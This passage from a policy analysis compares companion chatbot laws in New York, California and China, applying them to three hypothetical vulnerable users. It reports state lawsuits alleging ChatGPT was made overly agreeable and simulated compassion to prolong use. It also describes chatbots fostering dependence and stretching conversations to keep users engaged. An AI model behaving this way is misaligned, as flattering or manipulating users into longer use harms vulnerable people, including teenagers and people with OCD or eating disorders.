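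The law joins these conditions with "and", so it covers only products that meet all of them. In New York, a character that remembers everything about a user but never asks how they feel is not an AI companion. Meta's Maestro of Movie Magic would not meet the second condition just by offering to recommend a film. A company could avoid the law by removing the emotional questions and keeping the memory. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and the maker of a general assistant might well describe its product that way.

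California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition, unlike New York's, does not mention retained information. A constant persona might therefore be enough to count as sustaining a relationship.

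California's exclusion is also narrower, because it covers only bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and many people use ChatGPT for both spreadsheets and company. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* states the worry for developers in its title, although the bill's sponsors said they were trying to protect children from companions.

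In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued final rules for services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking. The rules exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

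New York has since passed a second law, Article 48, which the governor signed on October 28, 2026. It covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including those that people wouldn't call companions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to under-18s.

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | China's interim measures | New York, Article 48 |
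|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 | July 15, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Whom it protects | All users | All users, with extra duties for known minors | All users, with extra duties for minors and older people | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company has not checked |
| Main duties | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | A similar protocol, published online | Intervention in emergencies, no encouragement of dependence, an easy exit | None of the twelve banned features |
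| Timed reminder | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users; at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators; fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) or an order to stop the service | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |

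China's fines are tiny for a large technology company, but the power to stop a service is significant. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba began withdrawing user-created characters before the rules took effect.

### What a timed reminder measures

The reminders differ in content as well as frequency. New York's notice under Article 47 tells users they are not talking to a human. California's also tells minors to take a break. China's tells users to watch how long they have been using the service.

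China's two-hour reminder applies to anyone who uses the service continuously, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the complete rules. Signs of dependence trigger a separate pop-up, which tells the user that an AI wrote what they are reading. Latham & Watkins' summary reads as if only users who show signs of dependence get the two-hour reminder.

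Suppose a sixteen-year-old talks to a character for seven hours without a break. New York's first law requires three notices, at the start and after three and six hours. California requires two break reminders if the company knows her age, and China requires three. If she instead spreads the seven hours over 42 ten-minute visits in one day, New York requires one notice, and California and China require no timed reminders. None of the laws specifies how long a pause must last before the count of hours restarts.

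The man with the front door would see even less, because thirty one-minute questions could ruin his morning but add up to only half an hour. A timer doesn't measure why he asks, which is what matters in his case.

The notice's content would not help him much either, because he already knows that ChatGPT is not a person and its answer about the deadbolt calms him anyway. For someone who turned to a chatbot out of shame, a reminder that no person is listening could even make it easier to confess again.

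Reminders are better suited to long sessions like the seven-hour Saturday. Someone absorbed in a story may lose track of time, and a reminder gives her a chance to notice how late it is. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's companion legislation, similarly told WSKG (2025) that the reminder interrupts the process by which people develop feelings for an AI. This is plausible but needs testing. Some users of calorie trackers find ways around the warnings, and people may soon learn to ignore a pop-up that they can close with one tap.

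### Three users under four laws

The table applies each law to three people, assuming they live where that law applies. The first is the man with the door, who asks a general assistant for reassurance. The second is the sixteen-year-old, whose companion character remembers her and asks how she is. The third is a woman with an eating disorder who uses an AI diet coach. Several answers depend on how a court or regulator would interpret untested wording.

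| | Man with OCD, general assistant | Sixteen-year-old, companion character | Woman with an eating disorder, diet coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Probably not covered | Covered: crisis protocol and notices that the character isn't human | Covered only if the coach simulates a relationship and asks about her feelings; same duties |
| California, SB 243 | Possibly covered: crisis protocol, but no timed reminder | Covered: crisis protocol and, if the company knows her age, break reminders and limits on sexual content | Possibly covered: crisis protocol, but no timed reminder |
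| China's interim measures | Covered if the chats count as continuing emotional interaction: reminders, and a pop-up if he seems dependent | No virtual partner or relative; other characters only in a mode for minors | Covered if the coach gives emotional support: same duties, plus any rules for health services |
| New York, Article 48 | No banned features once the company has checked his age | Covered: no suggestion of human feelings or a relationship, and no memory of personal matters | No banned features once the company has checked her age |

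These laws help the man least. Even where one covers his assistant, the company could meet the crisis and disclosure duties while the assistant still told him every morning that the door is locked. China's rules come closest to addressing his problem, because they forbid companies to pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction. But the same clause refers to harm to real relationships, and he might show little of that if he still goes to work and talks to his wife. His questions may also seem too ordinary for anyone to recognise them as dependence.

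A crisis protocol could respond wrongly to some people with OCD, who have unwanted, frightening thoughts of hurting themselves but no wish to do so. If they describe such a thought to a chatbot and it refers them to a suicide hotline, they may take the referral as confirmation that they are dangerous. Missing someone who is suicidal would be far worse, so lawmakers have good reason to accept some of these mistakes.

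Small details of the woman's diet coach could decide whether New York's Article 47 applies to it. Asking her unprompted, "How are you feeling about food today?" counts towards the law's definition of a companion, but asking "What did you eat today?" probably doesn't. The second question may do more to set off her calorie counting. The law also defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury", which does not clearly include a diet that is making someone ill.

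China's rules might protect her more, but translations of the relevant clause differ. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists content that harms users' physical health as a separate ground for a ban. Latham & Watkins' translation links that harm to content about self-harm and suicide. The clause would plainly cover harmful advice about food only under the first translation.

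Lawmakers had teenagers in mind, and teenagers get the most protection. One of China's rules would also help adults who struggle to stop. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly and may not prolong it to keep them there. This would prohibit the "one more thing" that kept people talking to Jessie in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. But the rule applies only when a user is leaving, so it would not stop the service from messaging them the next morning.

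### What happens when a law limits memory

Article 48 prohibits chatbots from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions. It also prohibits chatbots from using information about minors' health or other personal matters that the minors shared more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

This rule could have prevented some of the harm to the student training for a half-marathon. If she were seventeen and lived in New York, it would bar her assistant from using January's note about eating clean to choose February's lunches or replace the cake at her friend's dinner. Article 48 also forbids content that promotes or facilitates disordered eating, which the other three laws don't name.

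But the same rule would block helpful uses of memory. If a seventeen-year-old with OCD told an assistant about her diagnosis and asked it to withhold reassurance, it could not remember that the next day. It also could not easily point out that she had asked about the same lock four times since Monday, because that would use personal matters from earlier sessions. On a literal reading, it could not even remember her peanut allergy when suggesting lunch. Article 48 has no exception for safety, so OpenAI's notes about earlier signs of suicide risk could also be unlawful when the user is a minor, unless the attorney general's regulations allow them.

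The ban also affects adults, because it covers every user whose age the company has not checked, and ticking a box to say they are over 18 is not enough. The man with the door would have to pass an age check before his assistant could use his standing instruction in a later session. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either requires no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

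The ban on unprompted emotional questions would stop a character from texting a teenager at midnight to ask whether she is lonely, but it might also stop an assistant from asking about her packed lunch when it notices she sounds frightened of it. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, raised this difficulty with the Associated Press, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

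Companies may decide it is safest to withdraw companion characters from teenagers altogether. Article 48 does not require any notice for users who are attached to a character, whereas China's rules require companies to announce the end of a service in advance where they can.

### Why lawmakers might still prefer simple limits

A rule that applies to everyone covers the many people with OCD who have no diagnosis, and it doesn't require users to give a company a record of their mental health. It is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can talk to an app for three hours and see whether the notice appears. Proving that a thousand accurate answers about door locks worsened someone's OCD, by contrast, would take expert witnesses and probably years.

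Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticise China's approach for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and propose also considering users' mental condition. This would recognise adults like the man and the woman with the diet coach as vulnerable. However, companies would then have to ask about people's conditions or guess them, and many guesses could be wrong, as the earlier example of a screening system showed. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a setting to limit repeated answers that any adult can turn on without giving a reason.

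Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a California law signed in September requires chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of risks to children and submit to independent audits. An auditor could look at patterns that a timer misses, such as a user asking the same question in 20 short chats. But the law is about children, and most people with compulsive conditions are adults.

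### Lawsuits that reach general assistants

Older consumer protection laws don't depend on any definition of a companion. On October 14, 2026, eight US states, including Iowa and Arizona, used theirs to sue OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June, and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.

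No court has ruled on these allegations. They fit the man's problem better than the companion laws do, because they concern a general assistant, include adults and treat agreeableness as a design choice. The states would still have to prove them, and it is hard to call a true statement about a locked door deceptive. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages. All of these could help the sixteen-year-old, but a break reminder is unlikely to help the man, who asks his question and puts the phone away within a minute.
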